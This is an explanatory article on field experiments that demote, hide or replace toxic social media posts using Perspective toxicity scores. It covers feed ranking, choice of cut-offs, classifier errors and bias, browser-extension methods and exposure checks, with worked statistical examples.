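# Field experiments that reorder social media feeds by toxicity score: what they measure and how they are analysed

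## How an experiment on toxic posts in the feed works

A feed experiment on toxicity is a randomised trial in which researchers reduce the number of rude or hostile posts that some social media users see, leave other users' feeds as they are, and compare the two groups. A computer program first gives each post a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find the post rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave the discussion. Researchers then move high-scoring posts down the feed, remove them, or replace them with other posts. Since 2022 researchers have run such trials on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter), YouTube, Reddit, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor and a large Indian platform, some with the company's help and some without. Few of these trials change only the order of posts, so it matters what happened to the toxic posts in each trial.

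### How a ranked feed chooses posts

The feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open a platform. On most large platforms, a ranking program fills it. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, explains how this works for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers every post it could show, and a light model narrows these to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each one. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score and sorts the posts by it, with some adjustment to avoid, for instance, showing several videos in a row. Many of the inputs record the user's own behavior, such as the seconds spent on status updates in the past 14 days or the number of times in the past week that the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts.

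X has gone further and released code for its "For You" feed, in January 2026, as PPC Land reported, and again in May. The documentation from X (2026) describes a model that takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and puts out a probability for each of fifteen actions the user might take on a post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

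Actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post carry negative weights. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15. An insulting post has only a 2% chance of a like, but for a user who tends to answer insults it has a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.32 and ranks above the photo. For a user who almost never answers insults, the chance of a reply is 0.5%, so the same post scores 0.045 and ranks below the photo.

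A ranking program can learn that a user likes rude posts even though nothing in that sum measures rudeness. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) explains how this can happen on an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and is given the pseudonym TipTop. The platform's ranking program describes each user by a list of numbers learned from past engagement. Most of the numbers have no plain meaning, but some may track a liking for jokes or for abuse, even if no one has labelled any post as either.

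### Why comparing users by what they see misleads

Among TipTop users whose feeds Kalra left alone, those who had seen the most toxic posts in an earlier month viewed 38 in a later one, while those who had seen the fewest viewed 10. If the heavy viewers also shared more toxic posts, their taste could explain both the viewing and the sharing, because their earlier engagement had "tuned" the feed to send them such posts. Comparing the two groups therefore wouldn't show whether the feed caused the extra sharing.

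A line of algebra shows the size of the trouble. Let a user's toxic sharing depend on exposure, meaning the posts the user was actually shown, with strength β, and on taste with strength γ. The gap in sharing between heavy and light viewers is then

gap = β × (difference in exposure) + γ × (difference in taste).

An analyst who attributes the whole gap to exposure assumes that the second term is zero, but the ranking program tends to make it large. A gap would appear even if exposure had no effect. Other factors, such as an election or a quarrel among friends, also affect both exposure and the outcome. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that purely descriptive studies struggle to tell cause from correlation, especially where feedback loops, ranking programs and social networks operate together.

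Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured how wrong the simple comparison can be, though for ordinary web links rather than toxic posts. They used an experiment in which Facebook randomly chose a small set of user-link pairs and withheld the feed stories showing that a friend had shared the link. This gave a trustworthy estimate of how much seeing a friend's share raises a person's own sharing. They then estimated the same effect without the random control group, by comparing people who had seen such a story with people who had not, and the result was 320% too high. Adjusting for demographics and other commonly used variables barely reduced the error. Adjusting for past behaviour close to the behaviour under study removed 91% of it, and a model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

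Statistical correction can therefore work, but it took a platform's detailed history of its users, and only the experiment could show that the correction had worked. Eckles and Bakshy also warn about rare or new behaviours, and toxic writing is rare. On Nextdoor, other members reported only about one in seventy comments by control users as hurtful or harmful before the first of two trials in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026).

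### What random assignment changes

Random assignment addresses the second term of the equation. A computer randomly puts each user, regardless of their history, in either the treated group, whose feeds the researchers change, or the control group, whose feeds they leave alone. People with a taste for insults and people with quarrelsome friends then end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions. The average difference in taste between the groups is therefore close to zero. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the changed feed is the cause.

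The same logic applies to traits that nobody has thought to measure. In a trial with volunteers, for example, both groups install the same software, so people willing to install research software are not concentrated in one group. Volunteers may still differ from other people, which affects how widely a finding applies but not whether the comparison between the groups is fair.

### One user, from the feed to the data set

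Dana, an invented user, spends part of each evening on Facebook and X. Her story follows the stages of a trial from the summer of 2022, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*.

Dana sees an advertisement and installs a browser extension, a small add-on that can read and alter the pages her browser loads. The description says the extension may improve her experience of the platforms but does not mention toxicity, so her feelings about toxicity are not her reason for joining. The extension gives her a user ID, and she is randomly assigned to the treated group. For the first 14 days, the extension changes nothing and only records what she sees and does, which gives the researchers a baseline. They can use it to check that the two groups started out alike and to compare each person's later behaviour with that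 person's behaviour at the start.

When Dana opens her feed on the fifteenth day, the platform delivers a slate, the batch of posts fetched at one time. The extension sends the text of each post to the researchers' server, which returns a toxicity score. In the 2022 trial, the extension then hid every post that scored above 0.3. On Twitter this took a median of 407 milliseconds, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. The table shows what hiding and the alternatives to it could do to an invented slate of four posts, one of them an insult.

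| Place | As the platform sent it (score) | After reordering | After hiding | After replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holiday photo (0.03) | Holiday photo | Holiday photo | Holiday photo |
| 2 | Insult (0.86) | Bicycle question | Bicycle question | A post from elsewhere |
| 3 | Bicycle question (0.02) | Grumble about buses | Grumble about buses | Bicycle question |
| 4 | Grumble about buses (0.21) | Insult | Next post in the feed | Grumble about buses |

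Reordering changes the position of posts without removing any. Moving a post down, called demotion, lowers Dana's exposure to the insult only because she will often stop scrolling before she reaches it. Hiding the post keeps it out of her view altogether, though it stays on the platform, where her friends can read and answer it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide to such experiments, treats removal as an extreme form of demotion. The two can have a similar effect in practice, since someone who reads thirty posts and leaves won't see a post 100 places down.

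Replacing a toxic post also adds a new one, so if Dana's behaviour changes, the cause may be the missing insult or the post that took its place. Kalra's trial is the extreme case because it replaced the entire ranked feed with posts drawn at random, so religious and romantic content changed along with the toxic posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five programs. Two only reordered posts, two replaced political posts with others, and one inserted news. Even reordering alone may involve more than demoting toxic posts. One program moved posts up for qualities such as curiosity and compassion and down for insults and moral outrage, and another ranked them by the positive qualities alone.

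Meanwhile, the platform's ranking program keeps learning from Dana's clicks. It has no information about the extension, which alters the page only after it has loaded. If she stops replying to insults because she no longer sees any, her predicted chance of replying to one could fall, and the platform might begin to send her fewer. The treatment would then combine the researchers' hiding of posts with the platform's own adjustment. A ProMarket article by a member of the 2022 trial's research team explains how the team checked for this. They compared the average toxicity of the posts that the platforms sent to treated users, before the extension hid any, with that of the posts control users received. The averages were the same, so the feeds had not noticeably adapted over the six weeks. This may be partly because the extension did not work on phones, where treated users could keep reacting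 to toxic posts as before.

By the end of the six weeks the extension has logged thousands of posts that Dana saw, together with her reactions to them and the time she spent. Where a company takes part in a trial, researchers can use platform records instead, the logs that the platform itself keeps of views, shares, posts and sessions. The volume is large either way. In their second Nextdoor trial Grüning and Katsaros had fifteen measures per person per day for 120 days, which makes 1,800 numbers for each of 100,000 people. Averaging over the days before and after the change reduces all this to a single row per user. Dana's might look like this, again with invented numbers:

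| User ID | Group | Toxic posts seen per day, baseline | Toxic posts seen per day, treatment | Minutes per day, baseline | Minutes per day, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Treated | 9 | 2 | 31 | 33 |

Her two extra minutes are no evidence of anything. She may have had a quiet fortnight at work. Only the averages over many such rows carry information, and the basic quantity that researchers compute from them is the intention-to-treat effect:

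effect = average outcome of all users assigned to the changed feed − average outcome of all users assigned to the control group.

The analysis includes all users, even treated users whose feeds barely changed. Some of them read mostly on their phones, and others saw hardly any toxic posts to begin with. Participants in the 2022 trial reported doing only 61% of their Twitter use and 56% of their Facebook use on a desktop computer. How much a feed changed depends on a person's habits and tastes, so keeping only the users whose feeds really changed would bring back the bias that random assignment removed. With everyone included, the result is the effect of being assigned to a changed feed, which is usually smaller than the effect of seeing no toxic posts would be.

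These experiments can be run in three settings. In a trial run by the platform, as on Nextdoor, the company changes its own feed for randomly chosen users. In a browser-extension trial, volunteers install software that alters the feed on their own computers, and the company need not take part. On an open platform such as Bluesky, researchers can build and run their own feed without partnering with the platform, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) points out.

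### What the experiments set out to learn

There were reasons to expect that reducing toxicity would make people use a platform less, but also that it would make them use it more. Grüning and Katsaros cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that engagement rises as a post approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when users say afterwards that they dislike it. They also cite Instagram's founder, who presented comment filtering as a response to toxic comments that keep people from enjoying the platform. The way toxicity is scored gives some support to the second view, because the score is based on human judgements about which comments would drive people out of a discussion. If those judgements are right, people should stay longer on a less toxic feed. Companies earn money from users' time and advertising, so the effect on use also matters to whether they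 would reduce toxicity unprompted.

A related question is whether people who see fewer toxic posts also write and share fewer. If hostility spreads through exposure, they should. If it comes mainly from fixed tastes, people may seek out the toxic posts their feed no longer shows them, and the number they share will fall by less than the number they see. This distinction is central to Kalra's trial.

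Researchers usually measure hostility between political camps as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Seeing fewer insults might narrow that gap. But toxic posts are a small part of what most people read, so removing them may not change a settled dislike. In the 2022 trial, the extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared in treated users' browsers.

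The effect on distress is perhaps the hardest to predict. A feed with less abuse may make the world look kinder. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, point out that even a hostile exchange shows a user that other people are present and paying attention, and that other people's bad behaviour lets users think well of themselves by comparison. Hiding abuse removes some of these benefits too. To find out which effect is stronger, they gave participants standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression at baseline, after six weeks of hiding toxic posts, and again six weeks later.

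## Scoring posts and setting a cut-off

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the Perspective classifier in 2017 and let researchers use it for free. Perspective supplied the toxicity scores for Kalra's trial in India, the second Nextdoor trial, the mental health trial and the two programs in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that only reordered posts. Its mistakes therefore affect much of the evidence on toxic feeds.

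### How Perspective scores a post

Jigsaw had human raters judge millions of comments on a scale that Kalra describes as running from "very toxic" to "very healthy". It then trained a model to predict those judgements from the text. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes the design at the time, in which a large multilingual model was trained first, and a smaller, faster model for each language was then trained to copy the large one.

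Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the classifier. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, they point out that Jigsaw's definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the raters' instructions let them apply the label if either condition held. A rude joke that drives nobody away can therefore get a high score, which weakens the argument for expecting people to stay longer on a feed with lower scores.

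Perspective also has no information about who wrote a comment, to whom, or in reply to what, so the same words get the same score between old friends as between strangers. It scores only the first 501 characters, and an insult after that point has no effect on the score.

### What a score of 0.7 means

*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of a score of 0.7, which is that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. This has some basis because the model learned from raters' labels, but it holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of raters object to comments scored 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores are not calibrated. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the company normalised them against a set of comments that, unlike any real feed, was half toxic.

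A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that 70% of the comments scored 0.7 in the balanced set were toxic. That score then turns up 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as often among toxic comments as among harmless ones. In a feed where only 3% of posts are toxic, the odds that a post with this score is toxic are

(0.03 / 0.97) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.072,

which is a probability of about 7%. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because posts in a feed differ from Jigsaw's test comments in other ways too.

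The score does not measure how bad a post is. In Kalra's translated examples, a crude jibe about a man who took government money for a toilet scores 0.643, while a post urging people to shoot "criminals" with designs on the country's women scores 0.399.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The company stopped handling requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. It says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

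Hartmann and colleagues compare possible replacements for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name, a practice that caused problems with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of either, but the definition of toxicity depends on whoever writes the policy, and small changes in wording may affect the results.

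Nobody will be able to repeat the earlier trials exactly, because new posts will need a new classifier, and a cut-off of 0.33 on Detoxify may not pick out the same posts as 0.33 on Perspective. Teams that stored their scores can still reanalyse them. A team could also score a set of old texts with the new tool and look for the cut-off that best reproduces the old decisions. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, so this matching is possible wherever the texts are still available.

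Exact repetition was doubtful even before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a collection of sentence openings used to test language models. About 10,000 of them had moved from toxic to non-toxic since the collection's release, and only about 200 had moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues report that the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. If such an update came during a trial, the same cut-off would hide fewer posts and the treatment would weaken partway through, though treated and control users would remain comparable.

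### Where researchers put the cut-off

A trial that hides posts has to turn the score into a yes or no. So does a trial that counts toxic posts. The cut-offs differ widely:

| Trial | Cut-off | What the cut-off decides |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi posts | 0.2 | Which posts count as toxic in the analysis |
| Browser extension, 2022 | 0.3 | Which posts the extension hides |
| Mental health | 0.33 | Which posts and comments the extension hides |
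| Nextdoor, second trial | 0.70 | Which posts and comments the platform hides |
| Nextdoor, second trial | 0.60 | Which posts and comments by users count as offensive |

Kalra checked the Indian cut-off against human judgement. Two Hindi-reading students labelled a random set of posts, and Kalra compared their labels with the classifier's at several cut-offs. One yardstick was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are really toxic) with recall (the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags):

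F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 was 0.321 at a cut-off of 0.1, 0.391 at 0.2, 0.459 at 0.3 and 0.341 at 0.35. Although F1 was highest at 0.3, Kalra gave priority to catching toxic posts, because they are rare, and used F1 only to choose between the two lowest cut-offs. All four values are poor, but not unusually so. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human coding of incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off.

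The choice of cut-off can change a result. In Kalra's study, the toxic share of the posts that users viewed was about 8% lower in the treated group than in the control group at a cut-off of 0.2 and about 5% lower at 0.3, but about 10% higher at 0.4. Kalra describes the findings as robust to the choice of cut-off, which is true at 0.2 and 0.3 but not at 0.4. Posts scoring above 0.4 made up only 0.3% of control users' views, so the reversal concerns a small part of the feed, but these are the posts that the classifier rates most likely to be toxic.

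Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues justify the 0.33 cut-off in their mental health trial as the point where at least a third of annotators would call a post toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading of the score, but the cut-off can still work well as a practical rule. In their Nextdoor study, Grüning and Katsaros use a cut-off of 0.70 and note that earlier work found lower ones effective. Their cut-off for what users wrote is lower, which captures more cases and helps because users so rarely write toxic content. None of the eleven posts Kalra lists as examples would have reached 0.70, but those posts are in Hindi, and a given score does not mean the same thing in two languages.

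### An example with 10,000 posts

In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores 10,000 posts, of which 300 (3%) are toxic and 9,700 are harmless. At a low cut-off, it flags 80% of the toxic posts and mistakenly flags 4% of the harmless ones. At a high cut-off, it flags 50% of the toxic posts and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts hidden | 240 | 150 |
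| Harmless posts hidden | 388 | 97 |
| Toxic posts still in the feed | 60 | 150 |
| Harmless share of hidden posts | 62% | 39% |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Most of the posts removed with the low cut-off are harmless, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless post in 25, because harmless posts far outnumber toxic ones. The high cut-off keeps most of these wrongly flagged posts in the feed but also leaves half of the toxic posts there. The two cut-offs have nearly the same F1 score, so F1 can't show which is better for a trial. Researchers have reason to choose the low cut-off if they want a large drop in exposure to toxic posts, and the high one if they want to be sure that toxicity caused any effect.

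*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* gives Perspective's AUC as 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on how rare toxic comments are, so a large share of the hidden posts can be harmless even when the AUC is this high.

### Which posts the classifier gets wrong

A filter built on Perspective's scores will tend to remove friendly comments that contain swearing and miss contempt that is politely worded. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the scores with people's ratings and categorised the comments where the two were far apart. Of the comments that scored high but that people did not find toxic, 82% contained profanity, as in "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Of those that scored low but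 that people found toxic, 39% were attacks on an identity group and 17% were political.

A toxicity cut-off hides more harmless posts from some groups of writers than from others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective flagged African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often, but missed much of the hatred aimed at minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* reports a more reassuring test, in which Jigsaw swapped identity terms in and out of English sentences and got an AUC of at least 0.96 for every term. But swapping terms doesn't test dialect. And if the AUC compares only comments about the same group, it would stay high even if all of them scored 0.2 too high, though a fixed cut-off would then hide many more of them. In a feed trial, users whose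 friends write in an over-flagged dialect get a different treatment from other users, because more harmless posts are removed from their feeds.

Scores also vary by language. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Another found that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. The Hindi result gives some support for a low cut-off in India. Nextdoor avoided the problem by scoring only posts from members who used the site in English.

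Many posts have no text to score, or have it inside a picture. Kalra used software that reads text from images, because TipTop's posts are mostly pictures with words on them. Stray and colleagues added the descriptions that platforms attach to photos and videos, which on Facebook are often AI-generated. They left posts without any text in place and reordered the others around them. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of German tweets, excluded 17,384 tweets that got no score because they contained only an image or were in an unsupported language. A hostile picture without a caption stays in a treated user's feed and is not counted as toxic.

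### Combining several scores

Perspective gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes, and researchers can combine them. In the mental health trial, one group's extension hid a post if it scored above 0.33 for toxicity or above 0.7 for "alienation", which means portraying people as inferior or as not belonging. Stray and colleagues used a weighted sum instead. Their program that moved toxic posts down ranked every post by

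score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity.

Bridging is the average of six scores for qualities that may bring people together: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Toxicity is the average of the scores for toxicity proper, identity attack, insult and threat. Persuasion is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and the combined average of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The team merged the last three because their scores tended to rise and fall together, so separate terms would have counted nearly the same thing three times.

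A post can score well on this formula and still be toxic. For example, a long account of a hospital stay that ends by calling the health minister a crook might get 0.5 for bridging, 0.3 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, which gives it a total of 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.15. A caption that reads "Lovely sunset" might get 0.1 for bridging and 0 for the other two, so it would rank below the hospital post. An effect of this program is therefore an effect of ranking by all three scores together.

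The formula gives no weight to nuance, profanity or severe toxicity, although classifiers for all three existed. There is a good case for omitting profanity, the largest source of false alarms. Severe toxicity would probably have added little. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* reports a median correlation of 0.85 among five Perspective scores, including toxicity, severe toxicity and profanity. The omission of nuance is harder to explain. Low accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, because the nuance classifier had an AUC of 0.88, slightly better than those for curiosity, reasoning and affinity, which the team kept.

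### Using one classifier to treat and to measure

If researchers use Perspective both to hide toxic posts and to count the ones that remain, the toxic posts it misses are neither hidden nor counted. In the example with the low cut-off, the classifier flags 628 posts and the extension hides them all, so a count with the same classifier would show a fall from 628 to zero. The number of toxic posts actually falls from 300 to 60, or by 80%, and the remaining 60 are the ones the classifier didn't flag.

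The 95% fall in views of offensive posts in the second Nextdoor trial is a figure of this kind, because the same score determined which posts to hide and which to count. It shows that the filter worked as designed, but people may have noticed a smaller change. Grüning and Katsaros also counted the posts that members reported, a measure that doesn't depend on Perspective. A second classifier can also help, though not Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's data and probably shares many of Perspective's faults. Having people rate a random sample of posts from both groups' feeds would be better still. Kalra's trial avoids half of the problem because it replaced the feed with random posts and used Perspective only to measure the outcome.

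### What random errors do to an estimate

Even errors that fall equally on both groups distort the results. Suppose that a user shares N posts, of which T are toxic. The classifier flags a share s of the toxic ones and a share f of the harmless ones. The number it counts as toxic is then, on average,

count = s × T + f × (N − T),

and a treatment changes the count by

change in count = (s − f) × change in T + f × change in N.

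The first term makes a real effect look smaller. With the low cut-off's error rates (s = 0.8 and f = 0.04), the classifier counts 0.8 × 3 + 0.04 × 97 = 6.28 toxic posts for a user who shares 100 posts, 3 of them toxic. If the treatment cuts the toxic posts from 3 to 2 and the total stays the same, the count falls by 0.76, or 12%. The true fall is a third, so a trial can miss a worthwhile effect.

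The second term can produce a spurious effect. If the user shares 85 posts instead of 100 but still shares 3 toxic ones, the count falls by 0.04 × 15 = 0.6, or about 10%. The user seems to have become more civil but has only shared fewer harmless posts. This matters for any trial where the treatment changes how much people use the platform.

When a filter misclassifies posts, the intention-to-treat effect is still a fair estimate of what that filter does, but not of what would happen if all toxic posts vanished and everything else stayed. Part of the effect may come from hiding harmless posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues partly addressed this by giving one control group an extension that hid random posts at a similar rate. That accounts for the effect of losing posts in general, but not of losing the friendly swearing that a toxicity filter tends to hide.

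## Changing the feed and checking what users saw

After scoring the posts, the researchers' software has to change the page without users noticing. The extensions in the 2022 trial and the mental health trial removed toxic posts after the page loaded. Reordering takes more preparation, because a program needs the full set of posts before it can place one at the top. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge therefore altered the data on its way from the platform's server to the browser, before any post appeared on the screen.

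### From the platform's server to the screen

Stray and colleagues used the same procedure on Facebook, X and Reddit:

1. When the user opens a feed, the extension intercepts the browser's request and asks the platform for a whole slate of posts at once.
2. It sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where classifiers score each one.
3. The server sorts the posts by score. Advertisements, like posts without text, keep their places.
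4. The extension passes the new order to the page, which displays it as if it had come from the platform.

The program leaves advertisements in place, so one that was third in the slate is still third after reordering. If treated users see fewer advertisements, it is because they scrolled less far or opened the feed less often.

Piccardi and colleagues also describe demoting selected posts without sorting the whole slate, by moving each one down a fixed number of places or a number that grows with its score. The extension removes the post, counts how many others the user scrolls past, and puts it back when the user reaches its new position. In their experiment on X, a classifier first picked out the political posts, and a language model then scored only those.

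The size of the slate limits how far a post can move. Stray and colleagues had planned to reorder the first 50 items on every page, but the final sizes varied:

| Platform | Posts | Comments or replies |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10, then 35 | 50, or all available |
| X | 50 | 50, or all available |
| Reddit | 50 | All available |

Facebook sends posts in groups of five, so reordering 50 posts at once would have made users wait for ten groups before seeing anything. The extension instead displayed the first 10 posts and fetched another 35 in the background. Once a batch was on the screen, posts could not move between it and the next one, so a toxic post among the first ten on Facebook could sink no lower than tenth place, while on X it could sink to fiftieth. Users who scrolled past the last batch saw posts in the platform's own order.

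An extension can also reorder only the posts the platform sends. Piccardi and colleagues point out that if a platform selects posts for engagement, even the lowest-ranked posts it sends may be highly engaging. A less engaging post that the platform ranked 400th never reaches the extension, so reordering can't bring it to the top.

### Making everyone wait equally long

Scoring 50 posts takes time. If only treated users had to wait, they might use the platforms less because the pages were slow, and the researchers could mistake this for an effect of the new order. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge therefore also sent control users' posts to the researchers' server, which returned them in their original order. The server responded after 500 milliseconds in every group, and the ranking programs finished within that limit in more than 95% of cases. The total delay was about one to two seconds on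 most platforms, because the extension first had to collect the posts.

Stray and colleagues raised the delay steadily from zero to 1,200 milliseconds over each person's first two weeks, before any reordering began, because a sudden delay of that length right after installation might have led people to remove the extension. The early increase also kept the slowdown from starting on the same day as the reordering, which would have made the change easier to notice.

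Equal delays keep the comparison between the groups fair, but everyone in the trial used a slower feed than usual. If slow pages make people stop scrolling sooner, participants would have seen fewer of the posts near the bottom, and demotion would have removed more toxic posts from view than it would at normal speed.

The trials that hid posts handled the delay in scoring differently. In the mental health trial, the extension kept each new post on X and Reddit invisible until its score arrived, and reserved its space so that the page did not jump. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could not do this on Facebook, where a toxic post may occasionally have appeared briefly before being hidden. They cite an additional experiment from the 2022 study in which neither hiding posts nor taking longer to hide them affected users' experience.

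### How far the posts moved

In the two programs that only reordered posts, the average post moved about 30% of the length of its slate, which is 15 places in a slate of 50, or 3 places in Facebook's first slate of 10.

A random shuffle gives a sense of how large this is. If a program puts n posts in random order, the average distance that a post moves is

(n² − 1) / (3n),

which is close to a third of the slate. For 50 posts it comes to 16.7 places. The two programs moved posts nearly as far as that, so their order had little to do with the order the platform had chosen. Since the platform's order reflects its predictions of what each user will respond to, the programs discarded much of this personal tailoring within the slate. A change in how much people use the platform could come from that loss as well as from the lower position of toxic posts.

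### Ten posts, two of them toxic

In a hypothetical slate of ten posts, the second and the fifth are toxic. The user always sees the first post and after each post has an 80% chance of going on to the next. The chance of seeing the post in position k is then

P(seen) = 0.8^(k − 1).

The toxic posts have chances of 0.8 and 0.41 of being seen, so the user sees 1.21 toxic posts on average. If the program moves them to positions 9 and 10, their chances fall to 0.17 and 0.13, and the average falls by 75% to 0.30, although both posts are still in the feed. If an advertisement occupies position 10, the lowest positions available for the toxic posts are 8 and 9, and the average is 0.38.

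The result depends heavily on how far people scroll:

| Chance of going on to the next post | Toxic posts seen, original order | After demotion | Fall | After hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.21 | 0.30 | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 1.76 | 1.29 | 27% | 0 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | None | 0 |

A user who always scrolls to the end sees both toxic posts whatever the order, although demotion may still affect that user by putting those posts last. If half the users in a trial scroll to the end and the other half follow the 80% rule, the average number of toxic posts seen falls from 1.60 to 1.15, or by 28%. Demotion therefore reduces exposure least for the people who scroll furthest, who may also see the most toxic posts to begin with.

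Hiding works equally well for all of these users, provided the classifier catches both posts. But it can disturb the page in ways that reordering does not. In the mental health trial, hiding a toxic comment on Reddit also removed the replies beneath it, and on Facebook the extension replaced the comment with the words "Deleted comment". On X, the extension left the original author's own posts in a thread visible, because hiding them would have left gaps. Besides changing the feed in its second trial, Nextdoor withheld emails and notifications that would have drawn treated members' attention to a hidden post.

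### Checking that exposure fell

A program can run as planned without changing what people saw, so researchers test for a change with an exposure check, which some papers call a manipulation check or a first stage. It compares the posts shown to treated users with the posts shown to control users.

In the 2022 trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that the posts and comments that control users saw had an average toxicity score of 0.063. Those that the platforms sent to treated users averaged 0.064 before the extension hid any, and those that treated users saw averaged 0.017. Since the feeds had not adapted, the drop came from the extension. The drop was about as large as the gap in baseline exposure between a typical participant and one at the 2nd percentile.

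Twitter puts many of the more toxic replies at the bottom of a discussion, behind a button that users have to click. The 2022 extension opened these sections automatically in both groups, so control users saw replies that they might never have clicked to read. This increased the difference in exposure between the groups. The comparison is still fair, but part of the drop in exposure comes from posts that Twitter had already made harder to reach.

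An exposure check can also show that a treatment was weak. In the first Nextdoor trial, the platform could hide a comment only after a member had reported it, and by then many people had often read it. For some comments, the wait was a week or more. Grüning and Katsaros found that treated members saw only 12% fewer offensive comments than control members. For the second trial, they redesigned the filter to score posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them.

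Measuring how far posts move cannot replace such a check, because it doesn't show whether toxic posts moved up or down. In the example with ten posts, demoting the two toxic ones moves the average post by 2.4 places, or 24% of the slate. If the program instead moved toxic posts from positions 9 and 10 up to positions 2 and 5, the figure would also be 24%, but exposure would rise fourfold. The 30% that Stray and colleagues report means that their programs changed the order a great deal, but it doesn't measure how many fewer toxic posts people saw. Their extension recorded each post as it came into view, but they have left the average toxicity of those posts to a companion study. A software fault also made the records of Facebook views from before September 2024 unreliable. As a result, the published evidence on exposure is weaker for the trial closest to pure reordering than for the trials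 that hid posts.

Even a good exposure check covers only what the software can record. The 2022 extension worked only on computers, where it hid 7.2% of the posts and comments on Twitter and 4.9% on Facebook. After accounting for the time participants said they spent on their phones, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that it removed 4.4% of everything participants would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook. The records can also contain small errors. When the extension in the mental health trial hid a toxic Reddit comment, the replies disappeared too, but it logged them as seen.

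Piccardi and colleagues also recommend recording what people saw in place of the posts that a program demoted or removed. If toxic posts are mostly about politics, for example, hiding them could replace political posts with posts about pets, and the change of topic might affect users more than the change of tone. In the 2022 trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a language model to sort posts by topic and found that the mix of topics had barely changed.

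### Large percentages of small numbers

A relative fall can look impressive when there was very little to remove. The following table compares the 2022 trial with Nextdoor's second trial.

| | Browser extension, 2022 | Nextdoor, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average toxicity score of posts and comments shown | Views of posts scoring 0.70 or more |
| Control group | 0.063 | 0.085 of 148 posts viewed |
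| Treated group | 0.017 | 0.004 of 143 posts viewed |
| Relative fall | 73% | 95% |
| Share of content open to removal | About 7% | About 0.06% |

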